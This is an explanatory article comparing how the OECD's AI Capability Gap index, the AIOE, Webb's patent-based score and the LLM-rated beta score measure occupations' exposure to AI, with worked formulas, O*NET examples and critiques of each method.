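# How the OECD's AI capability measures compare with other indices of occupational exposure to AI

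## What an occupational exposure measure is and how it is built

An occupational exposure measure gives every occupation in an economy a score for how far artificial intelligence could perform or assist the occupation's work. Governments and researchers use the scores to estimate which workers AI might affect and where to spend money on retraining. The scores describe what is technically possible and do not forecast job losses.

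Several such measures exist, and they start from very different material. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, published in May 2026 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, is the newest. It compares current AI capabilities with what each occupation requires. Earlier, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from the abilities that workers need, Michael Webb from the texts of patents, and Tyna Eloundou and colleagues from lists of job tasks. The resulting rankings differ, sometimes a great deal, and understanding why requires knowing how researchers arrive at a score.

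Researchers build an exposure measure in three steps. First, a rater judges what AI can do. The rater may be a panel of experts, a crowd of online workers or a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which is trained on text and can read, write and reason in language. Webb replaces the rater with a program that compares the wording of patents with the wording of tasks. Second, the researchers link this judgement to a description of jobs. Third, they add up the results into one number per occupation.

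Raters often do the first two steps at once. A rater who reads the task "interview clients about their income" and decides whether an LLM could help with it has both judged the AI and linked it to a job. If the rater instead scores AI on listening in general, someone still has to work out how much listening a given job involves.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2017) built the best-known predecessor of these measures without an adding-up step. According to *Workers' exposure to AI*, a research brief that the International Labour Organization (ILO) published in February 2026, they asked machine-learning experts whether whole occupations were automatable, then trained a statistical classifier on the answers to predict the results for other occupations. Low-paid routine jobs came out most at risk, and the correlation between the risk scores and wages is -0.56 (on a scale from -1 to 1).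 The experts wrongly assumed that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine thinking work.

### O*NET and the description of jobs

Most exposure studies take their descriptions of jobs from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor developed. Harris and Dahlke (2025), in *Updates to Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*, count 923 occupations with data in the release they used. O*NET has many descriptors for each occupation, including skills, knowledge, working conditions and software. The descriptors that matter most for the measures compared here are tasks and abilities.

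O*NET describes the tasks of tax preparers in short statements specific to that job. O*NET OnLine's *Tax Preparers* lists computing the tax owed and completing the forms, applying deductions and credits to keep the client's bill down, and interviewing clients about income and expenses. My Next Move's *Tax Preparers*, on a sister site, also lists giving taxpayers enough advice to complete a form correctly. People who hold the job say whether each task is relevant to them, how often they do it and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important it is. According to O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, a task counts as "core" if at least 67% of job holders call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more. O*NET labels the remaining tasks "supplemental".

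O*NET uses the same list of 52 abilities for every occupation, ranging from oral comprehension (understanding what people say) and deductive reasoning to manual dexterity, stamina and night vision. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, explain that eight trained analysts rate the abilities for each occupation, instead of job holders, because workers know their daily tasks best but analysts better understand the ability definitions. Some workers may also inflate their ratings to influence decisions about pay.

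The analysts rate each ability on importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. Importance is how much the ability matters to doing the job, and level is how much of the ability the job demands. Each level scale has its own examples to mark points along it. Speaking is a skill, but its level scale works the same way. On that scale, expressed out of 100, greeting tourists sits at 28, interviewing job applicants at 57 and arguing a case before the US Supreme Court at 85.

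For tax preparers, O*NET gives oral comprehension an importance of 4.00 and a level of 4.00. Manual dexterity gets 1.38 and 0.38. Peripheral vision gets the lowest possible rating on both, and O*NET marks its level as not relevant to the job. The two 4.00s look alike but are not, because the scales have different ends. O*NET OnLine converts both to a 0–100 scale with a simple formula:

standardized score = (rating − lowest possible rating) ÷ (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating) × 100

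On a scale of 0 to 100, an importance rating of 4.00 becomes (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) × 100 = 75, and a level rating of 4.00 becomes 4 ÷ 7 × 100, or about 57.

For mathematicians, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.13, barely above the figure for tax preparers, but a level of 5.13. An AI system that could understand speech up to level 4.5 on this scale would meet the requirement for tax preparers but not for mathematicians. A measure that used importance alone would treat the two jobs as almost identical on this ability, so it matters whether and how a measure uses level ratings.

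These ratings describe human work fairly well. In the latest batch of 78 occupations, Burgoyne and Reeder report a median reliability of 0.98 for both importance and level within an occupation, where 1 would mean that the analysts' ratings ordered and spaced the abilities with perfect consistency. Reliability is lower for a few abilities when analysts compare occupations with one another (the lowest is 0.62, for the importance of selective attention). Most occupations in a batch have been rated before, and the analysts can consult the earlier averages, so some of the agreement probably comes from those averages. The ratings cover only what people need to do the work, so an exposure measure needs a separate judgement of what AI can do.

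Each release of the database also mixes new descriptions with older ones. Release 31.0, for example, included new task ratings for 205 occupations and new ability and skill data for 157, out of more than 900, according to O*NET's release notes. The database also describes American jobs, and the ILO warns that people with the same job title can do quite different tasks in another country, especially a poorer one.

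### Adding up to one score

Suppose a tax preparer's job consisted of only four tasks, and a rater marked two of them as exposed to AI. The tasks below are real, but the marks and importance ratings are invented.

| Task | Exposed? | Importance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax and complete forms | Yes | 5 |
| Apply deductions and credits | Yes | 4 |
| Interview clients | No | 3 |
| Advise taxpayers | No | 3 |

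With equal weights, the score is the share of tasks that the rater marked: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. With importance weights, each task counts in proportion to its rating:

score = (sum of the importance of exposed tasks) ÷ (sum of the importance of all tasks) = (5 + 4) ÷ (5 + 4 + 3 + 3) = 0.60

Weighting the tasks by importance raises the job's exposure score, although the rater's judgements about AI are the same. If the rater had marked the two client-facing tasks instead, the equal-weight score would still be 0.50, but the weighted score would fall to 0.40. The weighted score also depends on the importance scale. Converting the same four ratings to O*NET's 0–100 version gives 100, 75, 50 and 50, which raises the score from 0.60 to 0.64.

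With real ratings, the effect can be much smaller. *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a Voorhees Center profile based on 2022 O*NET data, scores the four most important core tasks for paralegals at 86, 84, 79 and 78 out of 100. If only the first two were exposed, the weighted score would be 170 ÷ 327 = 0.52, against 0.50 with equal weights. These scores are close together because they cover only the top tasks, and a full list with supplemental tasks would vary more. Still, the example suggests that judging which tasks are exposed usually matters more than the weights.

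The score of 0.52 weights tasks by importance rather than time, so it does not mean that AI could take over 52% of a paralegal's hours. Preparing for trial is the third most important task in the Voorhees Center's profile, but its frequency is only "more than yearly", whereas paralegals prepare affidavits and letters several times a day. A measure that weighted tasks by frequency would give yet another score.

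Ability-based measures use the same arithmetic with abilities in place of tasks. They require fewer judgements, since 52 judgements about AI cover every occupation, while tasks have to be judged one by one. They are also less detailed, because two occupations with similar ability ratings will get similar scores however different their work is.

### Exposure, automation, adoption and job loss

The word "exposure" covers both automation, where AI does a task alone, and assistance, where a person does it faster or better with AI's help. A tax preparer whose software fills in the whole form and one who uses a chatbot to check an obscure deduction may both hold "exposed" jobs, but their prospects differ. The ILO criticizes the literature for lacking a shared interpretation of the term. Some researchers mean the risk of automation, others the potential for assistance, and others simply the potential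 for change, and policymakers frequently treat these as interchangeable. The brief's own opening summary describes exposure indicators as estimates of how far AI systems "can substitute for humans in specific tasks", which leaves out assistance.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, label tasks separately for each of 124 countries, distinguishing automation that replaces labour from automation that adds to what workers can do. They object to the common practice of giving a task or occupation one fixed score, because the same technology can affect work differently in different places.

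An employer will adopt AI for a task it can do only if it is worth the cost, the law allows it, and the office has the equipment and organisation to make it work. Exposure measures typically leave out wages and prices. A tax office with low-paid seasonal staff and one with highly paid accountants would therefore get the same score for the same tasks, even though the second has far more reason to buy the software.

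Adoption doesn't determine what happens to jobs either. If AI makes tax returns cheaper to prepare, more people may pay for help with them, and the office may end up hiring. The ILO points out that such productivity gains have historically contributed to net job growth despite the automation of tasks. Jobs with low exposure scores can also disappear. The brief's example is the typewriter mechanic. A task-by-task rating would have put the job at low exposure because nobody built a robot to align keys and repair ribbon mechanisms, but the work disappeared when offices stopped using typewriters. AI can also affect workers indirectly. If it displaced paralegals and accountants, some of them would look for work in compliance or auditing and compete with the people already there, regardless of those occupations' own scores.

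The ILO therefore recommends treating exposure scores as early warnings that the content of a job may change, and reading them alongside data on employment, wages and actual use of AI. This advice seems to fit what goes into the scores. We would need data on later outcomes to test whether the scores also track what happens to jobs, because how researchers built them can't settle that.

The four measures carry out the three steps differently. The OECD's AI Capability Gap index measures how far current AI falls short of an occupation's requirements, so a lower gap means higher exposure. It is based on nine AI Capability Indicators, scales that an OECD team developed with over 50 outside experts. Felten, Raj and Seamans created the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). Webb's AI score measures the overlap between AI patents and job tasks. The beta score is the main index of Eloundou and colleagues.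 The last column gives years of publication, so the underlying ratings, or patents in Webb's case, must be older.

| Measure | What the rating covers | Rater | Part of the job description | Ratings no later than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Capability Gap index | AI's level on nine human-ability scales | OECD team and outside experts | Requirements in the same nine domains | 2026 |
| AIOE | How closely AI applications relate to human abilities | Online crowd workers | Abilities | 2021 |
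| Webb's AI score | Overlap in wording between AI patents and tasks | None (text matching) | Tasks | 2020 |
| Beta score | Whether an LLM could speed up a task | People and an LLM | Tasks | 2024 |

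## The OECD measure: AI capability levels set against job requirements

The AI Capability Gap index comes from Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills, a project at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI). The project's purpose is partly educational, because governments need to know which abilities people should still learn if machines can do more of what schools teach. The project's publications go back to 2017, according to its OECD home page.

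The OECD already ran large tests of human skills. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years, and its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests adults. Researchers occasionally gave AI such tests too, and in 2023 the project published a short comparison of GPT, the family of LLMs behind ChatGPT, with 15-year-olds taking PISA.

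AI's test scores turned out to be a poor guide to whether it can do a job. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post from June 2025, notes that ChatGPT can beat most students on tests like PISA, and then asks whether AI could manage a rowdy class, lay a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract. Written tests for students don't need to cover basic abilities such as holding a conversation or picking up objects, because a student who does well can usually do those too, but we can't assume the same of AI.

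Computer scientists have their own benchmarks for AI, but few outsiders can interpret the results. The team gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions. An employer can't tell from that score what the model could do in an office. The team therefore used PISA and PIAAC mainly as inspiration and wrote its own scales, the AI Capability Indicators, which it released in a beta (trial) version on 3 June 2025.

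### Nine scales with five levels

Each scale covers one area of human ability and has five levels, ordered by how hard they are for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages with Google Search. A system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD included in its technical report but left out of the beta.

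The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* and describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Scale | AI's level | Main weaknesses that the experts saw |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Poor analytical reasoning, false statements |
| Social interaction | 2 | LLMs have no body and little social perception; social robots solve only basic problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | LLMs meet some level 3 requirements but are too unreliable |
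| Creativity | 3 | LLMs, typically at level 2, stay close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or in the objects themselves |
| Manipulation | 2 | Trouble with cluttered or changing surroundings |
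| Robotic intelligence | 2 | No reliable multi-step work or collaboration with people |

The problem-solving scale illustrates how much a single level includes. A level 2 system combines calculation with reasoning about matters such as space and time, and solves professional problems already stated in the standard terms of the field. Logistics planning programs are at this level, although they plan logistics far better than people do. Level 3 includes solving problems described in ordinary language.

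The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates the midpoint of the scale with a pandemic scenario. AI spots a new disease in scattered data, runs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories, proposes a treatment and helps to design a vaccine. People still handle crisis management and ethical questions, because AI at this level is weaker at social and ethical reasoning. Level 4 includes the problem solving teachers do when they work out from classroom events why a pupil is stuck and how to get past the obstacle. Level 5 covers all human problem solving.

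A system that helps to design a vaccine is far more capable than a logistics planner, and AI could improve a great deal between the two without any change in its rating.

### How experts reached the ratings

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the scales. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, they aimed to find the highest level on each scale at which AI performs reliably. The evidence included benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems. The experts judged how relevant each test was to the human ability in question, and used their own judgement where no good test existed. They relied on judgement most often at the upper levels, because researchers have built standard benchmarks mainly for the middle ones. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024, some assessing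 the whole framework and others only the scales in their own field.

The experts placed LLMs such as GPT-4o on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language, then rounded up to 3. A level 3 system reliably understands and produces meaningful text, works in many languages, handles speech and images, and reasons well about logical and social matters. The experts found that LLMs did most of this, but that they also reasoned poorly when a problem needed careful analysis, could not learn as they went along, and "hallucinated" (presented false information as fact).

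The OECD's two descriptions of the rule for such cases don't quite agree. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, but in its chapter on method, it says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level. The language rating follows the looser rule. As a result, a job that needs level 3 language will show no language gap even if the work depends on the kind of analysis that the experts found lacking.

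Each rating also describes the best system of any kind, so the nine ratings together don't describe any one product. AI's level 3 rating for creativity comes from AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in chess and similar games, but that kind of creativity is of little use in a field such as advertising. In problem solving, the top systems are older, rule-based programs at level 2, and *From PISA to AI* puts LLMs at level 1. The OECD acknowledges that the scales reflect the general state of the art and that narrow capabilities may be hard to combine in one system. For an occupation that needs several abilities at once, the ratings may therefore make AI look closer to meeting the requirements than any available system is.

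### From AI levels to job requirements

The project rates capabilities instead of tasks for two reasons. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for anyone to follow, and a single task usually requires several abilities that AI may have to very different degrees. The OECD also points to the limits of Anthropic's AI Economic Index, which matched millions of conversations with the Claude models to O*NET tasks. The index covers only the work that people bring to a chatbot, whereas the OECD's nine scales also cover robots and machine vision.

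The OECD measure still needs a required capability level for each job. In June 2025, the OECD's *Policy use cases* set out a plan to survey job experts about the levels that occupations and tasks require. AI tools and statistical methods would then extend the answers to every occupation in O*NET and in ESCO, the European classification of occupations and skills. The team could then calculate how far AI fell short of the required levels.

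The plan included an example from teaching, the task of adapting methods and materials to students' needs and interests. The team judged that this takes level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction. AI's levels were 3, 2 and 2, leaving gaps of two, two and three levels. The OECD calls these early judgements tentative, and they look demanding. An LLM can rewrite a worksheet for weaker readers without any rapport with the class, and a high requirement for the whole task hides the part an LLM can do.

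The OECD published its results for all occupations on 26 May 2026 in *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, No. 59 in its Artificial Intelligence Papers series. The team intends the measure as a guide to how AI could affect jobs, skills and schooling over the next five to ten years. The abstract doesn't give the formula for the index, name the people who set the required levels or indicate whether they followed the 2025 plan. It also doesn't mention any comparison with other exposure indices. The "AI Catch-Up Index" may be an earlier version of the idea. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, it linked the scales to occupational data in 2025.

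The scores are harder to interpret without the formula. Suppose a job needs level 4 in language and level 1 in manipulation, while AI is at 3 and 2. If AI's one-level surplus in manipulation cancels its one-level shortfall in language, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is 1. (This example is invented and isn't a guess at the OECD's method.) The scores for desk and manual jobs also depend on whether the formula counts manipulation as heavily as language or weights each ability by its importance to the job.

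A gap at or near zero means that current AI matches, or nearly matches, what the job demands, according to the financial trade article *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (InvestmentNews, 2026). It doesn't mean that the job will disappear. The OECD's 2025 plan went further, describing occupations where AI has all the required capabilities as "allowing full automation". That seems too strong, because AI can be rated at a level when it meets only most aspects of it. A bookkeeping clerk's job might show no gap even though the software occasionally invents a figure, so someone would still need to check the books.

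### Which occupations come out as most exposed

InvestmentNews gives overall scores for seven occupation groups:

| Occupation group | Gap index (lower = more exposed) |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Office work has the smallest gap of any major group, and community and social service has the largest. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists the four most exposed groups in the same order but doesn't give the figures. The pattern also fits the abstract of *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, which places AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions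 and responsibility.

Billing clerks, file clerks, word processors, data entry keyers, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks all score at or near zero. The least exposed occupations include chief executives, psychiatrists, ophthalmologists, anesthesiologists, firefighters, judges and lawyers, but AIOE ranks lawyers and many teachers among the more exposed.

Production and food preparation come right after office work, even though robots got only a 2 for both manipulation and robotic intelligence. Some manual jobs may not need much more than that. In its comments on the manipulation scale, the OECD points out that robots will affect jobs wherever employers can standardize the objects and the surroundings, as they do in factories. Firefighters also do physical work, but in burning buildings, which employers can't standardize. How predictable the surroundings are probably explains much of the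 difference between these jobs.

The overall score can hide why a job is exposed. InvestmentNews notes that a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker may both have low gaps, but the keyer's job is threatened by language and reasoning systems and the warehouse worker's by robots. Moving the keyer into warehouse work would only exchange one kind of exposure for another. The nine separate gaps should be more useful than the overall score for decisions about retraining.

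### What happens if AI improves by one level

The gaps shrink as AI's ratings rise. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work to programmers, mathematicians, people who work in business and finance, and some managers and life scientists. The low exposure of many professional jobs therefore depends on a difference of one level on five-level scales.

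Some of this advance has probably happened already. The November 2024 ratings cover GPT-4o and a preview version of o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The project team left the AI agents of 2025 and later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition. In *From PISA to AI*, it promised an update for early 2026. The abstract of *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* refers to "current" AI capabilities without dating the ratings, so it isn't clear whether the index includes that update.

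If the index still uses the 2024 ratings, they are two years old. AI systems have since become much better at reasoning and at long computer tasks, and weak reasoning was one of the main reasons LLMs did not rate higher on the language scale. In that case, the published gaps for desk jobs are probably too large. Even ratings updated in early 2026 would miss most of that year's models. For professional work, the one-level scenario may be a better guide in late 2026 than the main results, though there is less reason to assume that the physical scales have moved as far.

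### Whether the scales can keep up

Although AI ratings go out of date, the OECD expects the framework itself to remain stable and informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. Its scales are tied to human abilities, which hardly change, whereas AI systems can quickly outgrow a benchmark with no human baseline. A stable framework would also take little work to update. As long as the jobs themselves don't change, the OECD can keep the required levels and revise only the nine AI ratings.

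This is an advantage, but the scales are less independent of current AI than they may seem. The team put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what remained difficult at the upper ones, which the OECD says indirectly explains why every rating was 2 or 3. The human abilities may be stable, but the borders between the levels reflect what was hard for AI in 2024. If AI progresses in a different order from the one the experts expected, a system might meet parts of level 4 while failing parts of level 3, and a single number would describe it badly.

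The levels also don't line up from one scale to the next. The experts expected hallucinations to end at level 5 of the knowledge scale. Critical thinking appears at level 5 of the language scale, but AI can critically evaluate knowledge from level 3 of the metacognition scale. One technical advance could therefore count as a small step on one scale and a very large one on another. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonize the levels. Some scales also compare AI with average people, while others compare it with experts. A one-level gap in language may therefore be quite different in size from a one-level gap in vision, yet combining them into an overall score requires treating them as comparable.

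Reliance on expert judgement is a bigger problem for some occupations than for others, because language and vision have decades of benchmarks while social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. Social understanding accounts for much of the gap between AI and teachers, lawyers and social workers in the OECD's results, so the most reassuring scores are based on some of the weakest evidence. An error of one level in social interaction probably wouldn't bring social workers (6.4) close to office clerks (0.8). The order of food preparation (2.5) and sales (2.6) is much less certain, and rounding up the language rating might have been enough to determine it.

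The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its ratings and with how it divided capabilities into levels, and it has asked them for corrections. Throughout the 2025 report, it stressed that the indicators were in beta, and it promised a full version once it had feedback and a systematic way of updating them. It also planned a monthly survey of AI experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to start in 2026. The survey would add more opinions and more recent ones, but tests for the levels that have none would address the reliance on opinion more directly. The OECD doesn't plan to start developing those tests until 2027.

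## The other three measures: abilities, patents and tasks

AIOE is the measure most similar to the OECD's, since both rate AI against human abilities. The OECD compares how good AI is at an ability with how good a worker has to be, while AIOE measures only whether a given kind of AI is related to the ability.

### AIOE: crowd workers rate abilities

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) starts from ten applications of AI: strategy games such as chess, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, image generation, reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing instruments in music. The list comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that tracked AI's progress. About 2,000 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace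 for small online jobs, judged whether an application could be used for each of O*NET's 52 abilities. The "relatedness" of an application and an ability is the share of workers who said yes, from 0 to 1.

The researchers then calculated two sums:

ability exposure = sum of the ability's relatedness to the ten applications

AIOE = sum of (ability exposure × level × importance) ÷ sum of (level × importance)

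The sums in the second formula cover all 52 abilities. Level (which the paper calls "prevalence") and importance are O*NET's ratings for the occupation, each divided by its highest possible rating so that the two count equally.

Suppose a tax preparer's job needed only oral comprehension (rated 4.00 for both importance and level) and manual dexterity (rated 1.38 for importance and 0.38 for level), with invented exposures of 6 and 2. Oral comprehension would get a weight of (4 ÷ 5) × (4 ÷ 7) = 0.457, and manual dexterity only 0.015. The job's score would be (6 × 0.457 + 2 × 0.015) ÷ (0.457 + 0.015) = 5.87, close to oral comprehension's exposure of 6.

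AIOE uses the level rating as a weight, while the OECD's index treats it as a requirement that AI has to meet. For example, mathematicians need a higher level of oral comprehension than tax preparers. In the OECD's index, this would tend to widen the gap between what the job requires and what AI can do. In AIOE, it puts more weight on an ability closely related to AI, so it tends to raise the score. This difference alone pushes demanding professional jobs toward lower exposure in the OECD's index and higher exposure in AIOE.

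Dividing by the total weight matters because some jobs require many more abilities than others. Before this adjustment, surgeons had the third-highest score and physicists the fourth. Afterwards, physicists ranked 61st and surgeons 387th, because surgeons also need many physical abilities that have little to do with AI. The researchers then rescaled the scores for 774 occupations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative score means only below-average exposure.

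Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the weighted abilities for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of AIOE and mathematical technicians at the 68th. Felten and colleagues trace the difference to the other 20%, which is almost entirely sensory abilities such as sight and hearing for accountants but nearly half physical abilities for technicians. It seems odd that an accountant's eyesight should affect the job's exposure so much. If the least central fifth of a job's abilities can move it by 31 percentile points, the index probably can't separate desk jobs very finely.

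Crowd workers may not know much about AI, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering. The results were similar, which suggests that the answers don't depend much on who gives them, though educated respondents could share the other respondents' misconceptions.

After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, produced a version for language models by setting the weight of language modelling to 1 and those of the other nine applications to 0. Telemarketers moved to the top, but the new scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Since dropping nine of the ten applications hardly changes the scores, the index is of little use for working out which advances in AI affect which jobs, though the high correlation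 could also be a sign that it is robust. The crowd workers linked all the applications mainly to cognitive abilities, so AIOE largely measures how cognitive a job is. The 2023 version also kept the original survey answers, so nobody had rated ChatGPT itself.

The OECD used an earlier version of the method four years before it published its own index. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, adapted a measure that Felten and colleagues built in 2018 from AI's actual progress between 2010 and 2015, such as falling error rates in image recognition. Georgieff and Hyee replaced O*NET's job descriptions with data from the OECD's PIAAC survey, which let them calculate exposure for 23 countries and give the same occupation different scores in different countries.

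Georgieff and Hyee found no clear overall relationship between AI exposure and employment growth from 2012 to 2019. In occupations where people use computers a lot, higher exposure went with faster employment growth. Where computer use was low, there were some signs that higher exposure went with slower growth in working hours. They suggest that workers with good digital skills can use AI to become more productive and move on to more valuable tasks, while other workers can't. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the pattern held for LLMs.

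### Webb's AI score: matching patents to tasks

Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) uses patents instead of raters to measure exposure. Webb reasoned that if inventors keep patenting ways for AI to do something, jobs that involve doing it are exposed. He selected patents that mention machine-learning terms such as "neural network", then used a program to parse each title and extract verb-object pairs. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents. The program extracted pairs from O*NET's task descriptions in the same way.

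As an invented example, suppose a patent is titled "Method for detecting fraud in card payments". The program extracts the pair "detect fraud", which makes up 0.5% of all the pairs from AI patents. An auditor's job has two tasks, "review accounts to detect fraud" and "interview staff", which contain three pairs: "review accounts", "detect fraud" and "interview staff". If only "detect fraud" appears in the patents and both tasks count equally, the job's score is (0 + 0.5% + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.17%. With real data, Webb weights the tasks using O*NET's ratings and groups similar nouns so that a match doesn't depend on the exact word.

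A score like this is useful only when compared with those of other occupations, so researchers generally use the percentile, from 1 to 100. Webb used the same method to calculate separate scores for software and robots, so researchers can compare AI with earlier technologies.

Brookings praises the method for describing AI's capabilities in "precise, objective terms". Webb doesn't ask anyone to guess what AI can do, but someone still has to decide which patents count as AI and which nouns belong together. The score also depends on wording. If O*NET described the auditor's task as "look for irregularities in accounts", the program might not match it to the relevant patents. Researchers can now compare the meaning of two texts instead of their words, which would help with this problem but not with the bias in what companies patent.

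Companies apply for patents when they expect to make money from an invention and want to keep rivals from copying it. Patents therefore tend to cover AI with a specific commercial use, such as detecting cancer, identifying fraud or controlling a machine, and many of these inventions come from medicine and industry. A general-purpose LLM can write letters, summarize reports and answer customers, but its developer doesn't need a separate patent for each use and may prefer to keep the technology secret. As a result, patents can miss much of what LLMs do in offices.

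Patents also take time to appear, and the ones Webb used predate ChatGPT. A patent doesn't show that an invention works well enough for anyone to use it. A hundred patents for mediocre fraud detectors would raise the auditor's score more than one patent for an excellent one. Webb's AI score is probably best understood as a measure of where inventors were trying to apply machine learning in the 2010s. It has an advantage over the other indices for that purpose because it reflects which inventions companies thought were worth the expense of patenting.

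### The beta score: halving the time a task takes

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) built a measure specifically for LLMs. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their raters judged whether an LLM could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped.

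The instructions told raters to imagine a worker of average skill using OpenAI's most powerful LLM. This system could handle 2,000 words of text at a time and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. Raters chose among these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The LLM doesn't halve the time, or it lowers quality | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
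| E1 | The LLM alone halves the time | Adapting computing principles to new uses |
| E2 | The LLM alone doesn't, but software built on it could | Prescribing allergy medication |

A further label, E3, covered tasks that needed image capabilities, but the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

Some of the examples seem to overstate what an LLM could do in 2023. Finding new uses for computers is research, and it isn't obvious that an LLM of the time could have halved the work. The instructions also list negotiating contracts under E2, with the caveat that many people would first have to accept the new tools. E2 requires only that suitable software be "easy to imagine", so the label depends on the rater's imagination as well as on the LLM.

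The researchers turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

alpha = share of E1 tasks

beta = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

gamma = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks

The 2023 paper writes gamma as zeta. If one of a tax preparer's four tasks were E1, two were E2 and one was E0, alpha would be 0.25, beta 0.50 and gamma 0.75. The half weight in beta is a conventional allowance for the extra investment that new software requires, not an estimate of it. The researchers count O*NET's core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones in some analyses and treat all tasks equally in others. They acknowledge that ignoring each task's importance gives some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

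People and GPT-4 both did the rating. The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models labelled most of the others. Few of them had worked in the occupations concerned. GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks.

| Score | Average, people | Average, GPT-4 | Agreement on tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.14 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.22 |
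| Beta | 0.30 | 0.34 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| Gamma | 0.46 | 0.55 | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement on alpha is not far above chance. People and GPT-4 each gave the label E1 to about one task in seven, and if both had chosen those tasks at random, they would still have agreed on about 75% of all tasks. The low correlation shows that they often chose different tasks. The researchers had also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to their own, so the two sets of ratings aren't fully independent. The two sets agree better on whole occupations, where some of the disagreements about single tasks cancel out.

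The best-known results use beta, which counts each E2 task as half a task. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. The task shares aren't quite literal, because an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks has a beta of 0.50 and so counts as half exposed. The estimates are for the systems of 2023 and the software that people then expected to build on them.

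The 19% figure depends heavily on how one counts additional software. According to the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but 49% did if E2 tasks counted fully. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* leads with a similar range instead. It estimates that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by LLMs alone, and just over 46% with additional software.

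### Newer models disagree about the same tasks

GPT-4 was cheap enough to rate every task in the database, and many researchers have since used LLMs in the same way. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested whether the choice of model affects the ratings. They gave three newer models identical tasks and the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

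*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. All three are far more capable than the LLM that the rubric describes, and they come from the same generation, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain a 3.6-fold spread. More likely, the models apply the rubric differently. For example, one may come up with useful software much more readily than another.

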